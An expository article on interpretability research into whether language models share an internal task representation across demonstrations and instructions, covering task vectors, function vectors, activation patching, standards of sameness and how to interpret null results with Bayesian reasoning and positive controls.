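# Showing That In-Context Tasks Share No Internal Representation in Language Models

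## In-context learning and how researchers look for the task inside a model

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task specified only in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and a suitable prompt can make its prediction serve as an answer. For example, a prompt for naming a country's capital might list solved cases (Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago, France with Paris) and end with Egypt. Another might state the task, "Map a country to its capital city", and then give Egypt. A competent model continues both with Cairo. Researchers call the solved cases demonstrations and the sentence that states the task an instruction.

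The two prompts share only the final query. Some part of the model's internal activity must mark the task as naming capitals rather than currencies or languages, because the correct answer for Egypt depends on the task. That activity is the task representation, which determines the input-output mapping the model applies and is distinct from the answer itself. Interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, asks whether the demonstrations and the instruction produce the same internal state.

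Showing that demonstrations and instructions produce a common representation of a task is easier than showing that they don't. A researcher can find a state that arises under the demonstrations, copy it into a run without them, and see the model output capitals. If the instruction produces the same state, or one with the same effect, the case for a common representation is fairly good. To show that there is none, the researcher has to rule out every form a common state could take, including a pattern spread over a dozen places in the text or the joint effect of a hundred small components. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared demonstrations with instructions on about 50 tasks. They found no common representation with their method, but added that they "cannot conclusively prove the negative".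 The strength of such a result depends on what the method can detect. Their method comes from a 2023 paper that combined a few older techniques.

### Tokens, layers and heads

The models in these studies are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries for GPT-2), and each token has a position in the sequence. The model turns every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers that keep their length the same. Each vector has 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2 model and 4,096 in GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers that was used in much of the early work.

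A layer adds to the vector at each position and does not overwrite it. The running total is the residual stream. If $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ stands for the residual stream at the last position after layer $\ell$, then

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms the vector at each position separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current position and the ones before it, and writes a weighted mixture of their contents into the stream at the current position. In the Egypt prompt, information about Tokyo or Paris can reach the end of the text only through attention heads. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, 448 in all; the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from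 Meta, has 5,120. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.

Activations are the values a model computes during a run, as opposed to its weights. Every attention head adds its output to the same running sum, the residual stream, so a researcher can record one head's output in one run and add it to the stream in another. The model's prediction comes from the last position, so most searches for the task begin there.

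### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. To look for the task, the researcher would run the model on many prompts about capitals, antonyms and plurals, record the residual stream at the last token of each, and train the classifier to predict the task from the recording. If it then names the task correctly on new prompts, the recordings contain that information, but the model may not use it. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group, point out that a probe needs predefined labels and that its results may not reflect how the model works. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), probing accuracy was 100%, but intervening at a single position transferred the task in 0% of cases. Intervening at several positions together, about 30% of the way through the layers, transferred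 it in 96%.

The logit lens needs no labels or training. It takes the model's last step, which turns a vector into scores over the vocabulary, and applies it to a vector from the middle of the network to get a ranked list of words. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. In GPT-2, the early layers tended to give nonsense or words of the right grammatical kind, and later layers gave guesses ever closer to the final output. The post calls the lens partial and gives a reason to expect failures. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the lens would return meaningless words. Researchers also apply the lens to single heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that some heads' outputs read as the name of the task ("capital city") and others'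 read as the answer ("Tokyo").

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the model's output by replacing it with one from another run and measuring the change. Probes and the logit lens can't show this because they don't alter the run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the saved clean value. If "Paris" becomes more probable than in the corrupted run, that component carries something that matters for the answer. Researchers can repeat this for every head to rank the heads and keep the top few, which is called localisation.

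The measure can be the probability of "Paris", or the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", rescaled so that 0 corresponds to the corrupted run and 1 to the clean one. Such choices change the findings. Zhang and Nanda observed that probability can overlook components that lower performance. In GPT-2 XL, they also found that corrupting a prompt by adding random noise to the subject of the sentence gave a peak effect in the MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping the subject for a similar one.

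Patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, but patching in activations from an Italian version of the original sentence shows where it processes the prompt's language and may miss the components that recall the fact.

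The direction of the patch matters too. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and patching corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) shows which are necessary to maintain it. Suppose a component C works only if both A and B are intact. Denoising A alone then restores nothing, because B is still corrupt, while noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, denoising A alone restores the behaviour, while noising A alone does no harm, because B is still intact.

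Ablation removes or neutralises a component and measures how much performance drops. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for the network.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model compresses its demonstrations into a single vector and then applies that vector to the query, the input that awaits an answer. Write $T$ for the model, $S$ for the demonstrations and $x$ for the query. The hypothesis is

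$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

The left side is the model's output on the whole prompt. The right side is the output of a function $f$ that takes the query and a vector $\theta$, which an earlier stage computes from the demonstrations alone. Their prompts joined each input to its output with an arrow, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", and they looked for $\theta$ in the residual stream at the final arrow.

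An ordinary run does not keep these two stages separate. Heads at the final arrow can read the query in early layers, so the state there may mix the task with facts about corn. They can also read the demonstrations in late layers, in which case a correct answer would not show that a vector had carried the task. To keep the real query out of the state, Hendel and colleagues ran the demonstrations with a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the state at the final arrow after layer $L$. To keep late layers from reading the demonstrations, they then ran the model on "Corn →" alone, replaced the state at the arrow after layer $L$ with the saved vector, and let the remaining layers finish. The test succeeds if the model still produces "Yellow". They chose $L$ by accuracy on separate development data, and the best value was a similar intermediate layer in all the models.

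They tested 18 simple tasks in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The procedure kept around 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with demonstrations in the prompt. With neither demonstrations nor the vector, the models scored 10–20%. For countries and capitals, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 86% with demonstrations, 84% with the vector and 17% with neither. The vectors also depended little on the choice of examples. Fifty vectors per task, computed from different demonstrations and dummy queries, formed separate clusters by task.

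In a further experiment, the prompt demonstrated one task (give the past tense of a verb) while the researchers injected the vector of another (give the "-ing" form). The model performed the injected vector's task in 95% of cases, and in 77% and 78% of cases for two other pairs of tasks. This is stronger evidence than the accuracy figures that the vector matters in a normal run, because here the model could have used the demonstrations and mostly did not.

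The logit lens decoded LLaMA 13B's country-capital vector into a list that began "Paris", "its", "capital". It decoded Pythia 12B's vector for the same task into "the", "in", "a" and a run of single letters. Pythia 12B still reached 58% accuracy with that vector, compared with 82% with demonstrations, so an activation may carry a task even when the logit lens shows no words related to it.

Hendel and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks were simple, that every answer was a single token, and that they had not explained how the vector forms or how the later layers use it.

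### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) independently reached a related result in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They first averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over many prompts that demonstrated antonyms. When they added this average to layer 12 of GPT-J as it processed a word with no demonstrations before it, the model produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they then studied individual attention heads, because these are the components that carry information from the demonstrations to the end of the prompt.

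Their procedure starts from 100 prompts for a task $t$, each with ten demonstrations, and includes only prompts that the model answers correctly. For each head, they average the output at the last token over these prompts to get $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$. Averaging mostly removes the effect of the particular countries and keeps what the prompts share, which includes the task and can include the prompt layout.

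The next step needs prompts from which the task is missing. Todd and colleagues shuffled the outputs among the demonstrations, so that Japan might stand beside Santiago and Chile beside Paris. A shuffled prompt has the same form as before and no longer specifies a consistent mapping, so the model gives the right answer less often. They then patched each head's average into the shuffled prompt, one head at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose. This gain is the head's causal indirect effect:

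$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] \;-\; f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

In the formula, $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer, $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the model's probability for $y$, and $:=$ means that the head's output is replaced by its average. The score is a denoising measure that tests one head at a time. The researchers averaged it over 25 shuffled prompts per task, and then over tasks, to get each head's average indirect effect, which they used to rank all heads.

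The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. On a shuffled prompt ending with Egypt, the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.08. Substituting one head's country-capital average raises the probability to 0.31, so the effect is 0.31 − 0.08 = 0.23. On another shuffled prompt, ending with Peru, the probability of "Lima" rises from 0.12 to 0.27, an effect of 0.15. The head's mean effect for capitals is therefore 0.19. If its mean effect for antonyms is 0.07 and there are no other tasks, its average indirect effect is (0.19 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.13. Averaging over tasks favours heads that help with many of them. A head with an effect of 0.36 on capitals and none on 17 other tasks would score 0.36 / 18 = 0.02 and would probably not be selected.

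For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues computed the scores over 18 tasks and kept the ten highest-ranked heads of the 448, because accuracy levelled off at about that number for most tasks. In larger models they kept more, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. One set of heads, $\mathcal{A}$, serves every task, and only the averages differ from task to task. The function vector is their sum:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

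They added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, at roughly one third of the model's depth (layer 9 in GPT-J, layer 26 in Llama 2 70B). The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, including country-capital. They tested only queries that the model answers correctly after ten intact demonstrations, so each figure can be read as the share of that ability the vector restores.

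| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled, with function vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Their initial method, averaging the whole residual stream, raised GPT-J to only 9.5% without demonstrations, so selecting heads made a large difference.

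The vectors also worked in text unlike the prompts they came from. Across 20 other prompt layouts without demonstrations, GPT-J averaged 40.0% accuracy with the vector and 6.2% without it, although results varied considerably by layout. In ordinary prose, GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the country-capital vector it continued with Amsterdam.

Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector triggers a computation rather than containing the answer. Its effect fell to nearly nothing when they added it in late layers, which suggests that the layers after the insertion compute the answer. Antonyms show that the vector $v$ is not a fixed step from one word's vector to another's. If adding $v$ to "big" gave "small", and adding $v$ to "small" gave "big", then $2v$ would have to be zero.

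The words that the logit lens decodes from a function vector also do not account for what the vector does. The country-capital vector decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", but the English-French vector decodes to meaningless fragments. When the researchers built artificial vectors that decoded to the same top 100 words as the originals, accuracy dropped from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms and from 83.2% to 58.1% on capitals.

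The causal indirect effect shows that a head can help supply a task when the prompt fails to, but not that the model depends on that head when the demonstrations are intact. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this dependence with mean ablation in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured the effect of ablation on 19 others. With ten demonstrations, ablating the heads with the highest function-vector scores reduced accuracy far more than ablating random heads. It also reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, and this difference grew with model size.

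Researchers use both task vectors and function vectors, and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) treats them as alternative accounts of how a model encodes a task. A task vector is the entire state at one position, and it replaces the state in the new run. A function vector contains the averaged outputs of a few attention heads and is added to the new run's state. It leaves out the contributions of all other heads, even those that write to the position the task vector is taken from.

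Most later searches for task representations grew out of the two 2023 papers, but subsequent work has found limits to their results. A single vector is not enough for some tasks, and *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that function vectors mix a concept with the format of the prompts used to produce them. Vectors from French prompts push a model towards French words, and vectors from multiple-choice prompts push it towards an opening bracket.

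## What it means for a task representation to be shared

The phrase "no shared representation" is incomplete without the cases being compared. These may be different ways of presenting one task, such as demonstrations of capitals and an instruction to name them. They may be parts of a single prompt, such as the demonstrations for Japan and Chile, or the colon before a question and the colon before its answer. They may also be different tasks, such as naming capitals and naming currencies.

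### Three scopes of sharing

Sharing can fail at any one of these scopes and hold at the other two. In the three imaginary models below, a representation counts as shared when the same attention heads write it. In model A, heads 1 to 10 write every task at every position of a prompt with demonstrations, and heads 11 to 20 do the same for instructions. The heads are shared across positions and tasks, but not across presentations. In model B, heads 1 to 10 write every task at the last token under either presentation, but a different group of heads writes at each earlier position, so sharing fails only within a prompt. In model C, each task has its own ten heads, which write it at every position and under either presentation, so sharing fails only across tasks.

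Real models show some of each pattern. *Causality ≠ Invariance* compared function vectors for seven concepts, such as antonyms and plurals, in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when they came from different question types. Vectors from the same question type had a mean similarity of 0.90, regardless of concept. By this measure, vectors for different tasks in the same format were more alike than vectors for the same task in different formats.

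Task information can be separated by token within a single prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) took states from several tokens of a prompt with demonstrations. The state at the colon just before the answer usually transferred the task to a prompt without demonstrations, but states at the other formatting tokens mostly did not. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the demonstrations are also stored separately, in three models of three to four billion parameters that sort sentences into two classes. About twenty heads in the middle layers read each demonstrated sentence and write its class into the state at its label. The stored contents therefore vary between demonstrations, although the same group of heads writes them.

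*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* is closest to model C. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, instructions and demonstrations mostly activated the same task-naming heads, but unrelated tasks, such as translation, often activated different ones.

Unlike the other two kinds of sharing, sharing across tasks can only be partial, because something in the model has to distinguish the capitals task from the currencies task. Tasks can share the attention heads that write the representation, or a component of the representation itself, such as a signal that the answer should be a single word.

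### Standards of sameness

The imaginary models settle sameness by counting heads, and researchers use at least four other standards. Two cases can meet one and fail another.

| Standard | The two cases must have in common | They may still differ in |
|---|---|---|
| Same heads | the heads with the largest effects | what those heads write |
| Same direction | the direction of the vector | the vector's length and the heads that write it |
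| Same subspace | a small set of directions that contains both vectors | the vectors themselves |
| Same effect when swapped | the behaviour that each vector produces in the other's place | the vectors and the route to the answer |
| Same decodable information | a classifier that names the task correctly in both | whether the model uses the information |

A small example shows how the standards of heads and direction come apart. Suppose that the residual stream held only two numbers. Under demonstrations, head 1 writes (2, 1) and head 2 writes (1, −1). Under instructions, head 1 writes (1, 2) and head 2 writes (−1, 1). The totals are

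$$\mathbf{d} = (2,1) + (1,-1) = (3,0), \qquad \mathbf{i} = (1,2) + (-1,1) = (0,3)$$

Both prompts use both heads, so the overlap in heads is complete. The cosine similarity of the totals is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}, \mathbf{i}) = \frac{3 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 3}{3 \cdot 3} = 0$$

A researcher who compared only head 1's outputs would have found a similarity of (2 · 1 + 1 · 2) / (√5 · √5) = 0.8 and might have reported a shared representation. *Causality ≠ Invariance* also compared vectors from only one set of heads, and found them nearly orthogonal.

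Whether **d** and **i** have the same effect depends on the later layers. A component that reads only the first number receives 3 from one prompt and 0 from the other, while a component that adds the two numbers receives 3 from both and responds identically. Checking for a common subspace doesn't help here, because any two vectors in two dimensions lie in the same plane. A common plane would be informative in a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, but a common subspace becomes less informative as the researcher allows it more dimensions, and searches for subspaces can produce false positives.

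The reverse case needs four heads. Under demonstrations, head 1 writes (2, 1), head 2 writes (1, 0), and heads 3 and 4 write nothing. Under instructions, heads 1 and 2 write nothing, head 3 writes (1, 1), and head 4 writes (2, 0). Both totals are (3, 1), so any layer after all four heads receives the same task vector from either prompt. A study that compared lists of important heads would find no overlap. Something like this may happen in the Llama model, where *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* lists two different heads in layer 17, one for a capital-city instruction and one for capital-city demonstrations. Both decode to words for "city", though similar words do not establish that the vectors are equal.

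To test for the same effect, that paper replaced the outputs of the task-naming heads in a bare prompt ("Japan:") with averages from other prompts. Averages from demonstrations and from several wordings of the instruction raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, naming the currency, did not, even though related tasks can use some of the same heads. Without this control, the gain might have been explained by the heads being active at all, rather than by the content of their outputs.

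Different task vectors can have the same effect. Li and colleagues compared task vectors for antonyms when the task stood alone and when it was the first step in a chain of tasks. The vectors were similar but distinguishable, and both led to the same answers. The difference may have reflected vocabulary in the rest of the chain or information about the later steps.

### Decodable, used and inert

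Information is decodable when a probe can read it from a model's activations, and it is used when it affects the model's response. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) defines use relative to a context. A representation is deployable for a context if it helps cause the model's response to that context, and inert for that context otherwise. It is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. A representation can therefore be used in one prompt and inert in another, even if a probe can read the same information in both.

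Their experiments had models learn an arbitrary map from text. The researchers assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid (4 × 4 or 5 × 5) or the points of a line (16 or 25), then gave each model a long sequence in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. As the sequence grew, the hidden states of four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and one OLMo 2 model, came to reflect the map, with the average states of neighbouring words moving closer together. The researchers measured this partly by correlating the distance between two words' states with the number of steps between the words on the map.

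The researchers then varied where the sequence appeared. When it began the model's own reply, the model only had to continue it, and reliably produced a word adjacent to the last one. When it appeared in the user's message, the model had to begin a reply and then give the next word, and it often failed. The hidden states reflected the map about equally well in both conditions, if anything slightly better in the second. Longer sequences did not eliminate the difference in performance.

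In a second task, the prompt continued with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it. Accuracy peaked at about 40%, on the small grid, while guessing among observed neighbours would score 33% on the one-step version of the rule. Some models passed 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so not knowing the rule does not fully explain the low accuracy. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models, which write out reasoning before they answer, did better when the map was a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

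Lepori and colleagues conclude that representations learned in context are largely inert. Their evidence is that the map was intact when the model failed the task, but they did not intervene on the map itself. A map that influenced the reply too weakly to produce the right word would give the same results. The model's success at continuing the sequence is also ambiguous, because a model can do this without using a map, by copying a word that followed the same word earlier.

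Li and colleagues compared decoding with intervention on the same prompts. They trained linear classifiers to identify which of 14 tasks a prompt demonstrated from the state at a single token, and tested them on held-out states. Accuracy was almost perfect at every formatting token and remained high among tasks with a common vocabulary. But when they patched each formatting token's state into the corresponding place in a bare prompt, only the state at the colon before the answer reliably transferred the task. The other states restored almost no performance on most tasks.

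The task can therefore be decoded at all those positions, but the states there do not all have the same effect. Whether a state counts as inert also depends on the intervention, because states from some of the other tokens partly restored the task when the researchers copied them to the colon before the answer. Li and colleagues note that they intervened on one token and one layer at a time, so they could have missed a representation spread over several tokens or layers.

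### The negative claim in full

A claim of absence that names its scope and its standard has the form "no representation of kind K, at sites S, has effect E in all the cases". With C for the set of cases, this reads

$$\text{there is no } r \in K \text{ at } S \text{ such that } \mathrm{effect}(r, c) \ge E \text{ for every } c \in C$$

Davidson and colleagues' result fits this form fairly well, since they concluded that demonstrations and instructions do not induce a common task representation "through function vectors". Here K is the set of function vectors built from 20 heads, S is the last token, C contains demonstrations and short written instructions, and E is a gain in accuracy on the task. The two kinds of prompt could still produce the same task vector in the sense of Hendel and colleagues, or a common state at some earlier position.

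Davidson and colleagues extracted working function vectors from instructions as well as from demonstrations, so each way of presenting a task had a vector that induced it. Their negative claim is that no single vector of this kind works for both. This does not mean that instructions produce no function vector.

The claim that no representation is shared by all the cases is also weaker than the claim that none is shared by any two. Suppose demonstrations and short instructions produce one common vector, while short and long instructions share a different one. No single vector covers all three kinds of prompt, so the first claim is true, but two of the three pairs share a representation. Studies with more than two cases need to report results for each pair.

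Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers who make causal claims about a model's internals to list the assumptions behind those claims. For probing combined with ablation, their list includes the assumptions that the representation sits in a few neurons or a small subspace and that ablation removes all of it. K and S cover much the same assumptions for a negative claim. None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu audited had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part.

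### Why the kind of representation needs a limit

Without K, the claim becomes that the cases have nothing in common of any kind, which is nearly always false. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer two different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights from a continuous distribution and a finite number of ordinary training steps. Rounding the weights or activations can in principle create exceptions, but billions of comparisons on six models found none.

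Write $\mathbf{r}(s)$ for the last-token state that prompt $s$ produces, and $t(s)$ for the task that the prompt specifies. Each state belongs to only one prompt, so a function $g$ can assign to every state the task of its prompt:

$$g(\mathbf{r}(s)) = t(s)$$

This function returns "capitals" for every prompt that asks for capitals, whether through demonstrations or an instruction. Because this readout works for all presentations, the two prompts always share the task by the standard of decodable information. This holds even if the model has not inferred the task. The theorem also applies to a network with random weights, and $g$ could read the task from that network just as well, because $g$ may simply be an enormous table of prompts and their tasks.

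Such a function may be too hard to find in practice. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) attributes the difficulty of reconstructing a prompt to the computation required, since each set of hidden states has only one correct answer. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm reconstructs prompts exactly, but it needs the states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. The argument also applies only to complete states. A single head's output can lose information about the prompt, so a claim about one head may be substantive without further limits.

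The problem remains even if we require the model to use the information. A common test of use is causal abstraction, in which a researcher proposes a simple algorithm and looks for network states that correspond to its variables. If swapping those states between two runs changes the output as the algorithm predicts, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm. The researcher matches states to variables using a function called an alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if this map is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The proof also assumes, among other things, that every layer retains the whole input and can produce every output.

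The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible alignment maps on language models of 31 to 410 million parameters and measured how often a swap had the predicted result on held-out examples. One task was to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The maps reached essentially 100% even on models with random weights, which could not do the task, so learning a suitable map is sometimes feasible. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model.

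The usual remedy is to restrict K to linear structure, meaning directions and subspaces. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this choice by noting that nobody has yet found a causal variable represented non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. It acknowledges non-linear codes in small networks trained to repeat sequences, and researchers dispute a similar finding in a model trained on the board game Othello. Sutter and colleagues are less confident. They cite evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly, and they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

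A negative claim restricted to linear representations therefore depends on an empirical assumption. If K is very narrow, the negative claim may be trivial, since almost everyone already accepts that no single head carries every task in every prompt. If the same search succeeds on a network with random weights, that suggests K is too broad.

### Hard cases

Two prompts may produce vectors that point in the same direction but differ in length. Suppose demonstrations produce the vector (3, 1) and an instruction produces (0.9, 0.3). Their cosine similarity is 1. If a later component starts the task only when the first number exceeds 2, the demonstrations trigger it and the instruction does not. A test that swaps the vectors without rescaling them would therefore show different effects.

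*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* reports a similar pattern. The task-naming heads gave larger outputs on prompts that the model answered correctly, and replacing their outputs in failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones corrected some of the failures. In a programming test, the researchers amplified the heads that decode to "Python" in prompts that asked for JavaScript. A small factor changed nothing, a moderate one made the model write Python 90% of the time, and a large one made it repeat the word "Python". If K allows rescaling, it is natural to call this one representation at several strengths. A researcher who claims that the effects differ should then report the strengths at which they tried the vector.

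Partial overlap is harder to classify. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and one can split them as

$$(3,1) = (2,2) + (1,-1), \qquad (1,3) = (2,2) + (-1,1)$$

Suppose the first vector comes from demonstrations and the second from an instruction. Their common part, (2, 2), might represent the task, with the remainders reflecting the style of each prompt. It might equally be something that all prompts with a short answer produce, with the task in the remainders. We cannot distinguish these possibilities from the similarity score, but we might by adding (2, 2) alone to a bare prompt, especially with other tasks as controls. If the model then names capitals, the two prompts share a task representation, whatever else they contain. If it does not, the common part is not enough on its own, though it may still contribute alongside the rest.

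The hardest case is two codes that merge. For example, demonstrations might produce (3, 0) and an instruction (0, 3) at layer 10, and a head at layer 14 might add the two numbers and so write the same vector for either prompt. The prompts would have separate representations at layer 10 and a common one after layer 14, so a study that examined only layer 10 could not conclude that the whole model lacks a shared representation. Davidson and colleagues saw some movement in this direction. Among the heads important for both kinds of prompt, activity under demonstrations and under instructions was generally more similar in later layers.

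However, representations can also converge in late layers because the prompts have the same answer. By the end of the network, any two prompts that make the model output "Cairo" have similar internal states. To show that the codes merged into a task representation, a researcher would copy the late state into a prompt that ends with "Peru". The state carries the task if the model then outputs "Lima", and the answer if it still outputs "Cairo".

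## What a failed search can show

After conceding that they could not prove the negative, Davidson and colleagues added that they "can only demonstrate that our methods did not identify them", meaning common task representations. Readers of such a result usually want to know whether the representation exists. Getting from the failed search to an answer takes an argument with two premises:

1. If a shared representation of the stated kind existed, the method would probably find it.
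2. The method did not find it.
3. So a shared representation of that kind probably does not exist.

Researchers who infer from a failed search that tasks share no representation rely on two premises, that the method would probably have found a shared representation if one existed and that it found nothing. They seldom test the first, and the second depends on what they count as finding nothing. Even if both are true, a shared representation may still be likely if it was likely enough before the search. For example, if a smoke detector that catches 95% of fires stays silent while smoke pours from the kitchen window, there is still probably a fire.

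### What a null does to the odds

Three numbers determine how far a null result should move someone. The prior, $\pi$, is the probability that the shared representation exists, judged before the search. The sensitivity, $s$, is the probability that the method finds a representation of the stated kind and strength if it is there. The false-positive rate, $f$, is the probability that the method reports one when there is none. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the representation exists after a null is

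$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

If a shared representation exists in 100 of 200 searches (a prior of 50%), a method with 60% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate misses it in 40 of those 100 and correctly finds nothing in 95 of the others. The representation therefore exists in 40 of the 135 null results, or 30%. With 95% sensitivity, the method misses only 5, and the share falls to 5 of 100 null results, or 5%.

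The table gives the probability that the representation exists after a null, for three priors and the same false-positive rate.

| Sensitivity | Prior 20% | Prior 50% | Prior 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 17% |

A null result from a method with 20% sensitivity should barely change anyone's mind. Someone who starts out 80% confident that a model reuses one representation for a task should still think it more likely than not after a null result at 60% sensitivity. A researcher can raise sensitivity by counting weaker evidence as a detection, but that also raises the false-positive rate. If that rate rose to 50%, a null result at 95% sensitivity would lower the probability that the representation exists from 50% to 9%, instead of to 5%.

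The calculation treats "a shared representation" as one hypothesis, though it covers several. Suppose the 50% prior is split equally between a representation concentrated in a few heads, which the method finds 95% of the time, and one spread over many heads, which it finds 10% of the time. After a null result, the probability of a concentrated representation falls from 25% to about 2%, while the probability of a spread-out one rises from 25% to about 32%. The probability of no shared representation rises from 50% to about 67%.

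A second method helps only if it misses different things. Two independent null results at 60% sensitivity would lower a 50% prior probability that a shared representation exists to 15%. But if the second method also ranks single heads at the last token, it will tend to miss the same representations as the first. If it misses everything the first one missed, the second null result adds almost no evidence.

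### Positive controls

Measuring a method's sensitivity requires cases in which the representation is known to exist, but nobody has a list of the task representations in a large language model. Published successes don't show how often a method misses, and failed searches may go unpublished. In psychology, Scheel and colleagues found that standard articles reported support for their first hypothesis 96% of the time, compared with 44% for Registered Reports, which journals accept on the basis of a plan before anyone knows the results (cited in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice by Patra and Jha, 2026).

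A positive control tests whether a method can find a representation that is known to be present. If the claim is that two kinds of prompt share no representation, the control needs to be a case where they do share one. Davidson and colleagues' method can find task representations in instructions and in lists of examples, but that does not show that it can detect one common to both. Their closest result to such a control is that short instructions (up to 16 tokens) and longer ones led to similar sets of top heads, so the method can detect sharing between two instructions that say much the same thing. How well it detects sharing between an instruction and a list of examples is unknown. One way to measure this would be to plant a shared representation in a model.

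A positive control can also reveal that a method does not work where a researcher wants to use it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gives an example from research on refusal in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*. To test whether certain directions in a model's activity lie inside a small subspace associated with moral content, he measured the fraction of each direction that falls inside it. As a control, he took directions extracted from moral content and measured how much of each fell inside the span of the others. At the token just before the reply of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, these scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. Even a direction that carried moral content would not have stood out from chance, so a low score could not show that a direction lacked it.

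The measure failed at that token because activity there varies along only about 15 effective dimensions. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction has a typical projection of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ on a subspace of $k$ dimensions. With $k = 3$ and $d = 14.7$, this is 0.45, so random directions score as high as the genuine moral directions. At tokens that carry the text of the request, activity varies along many more dimensions and the measure can work.

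An intervention may also fail because the outcome has little room to change. Reblitz-Richardson swapped content between prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, which already refused 83% to 100% of the relevant prompts, and refusals moved erratically in both directions. The same swap changed the model's moral judgements consistently, so the swap did work. A study of shared task representations has the same problem if it adds a vector to prompts the model already answers correctly.

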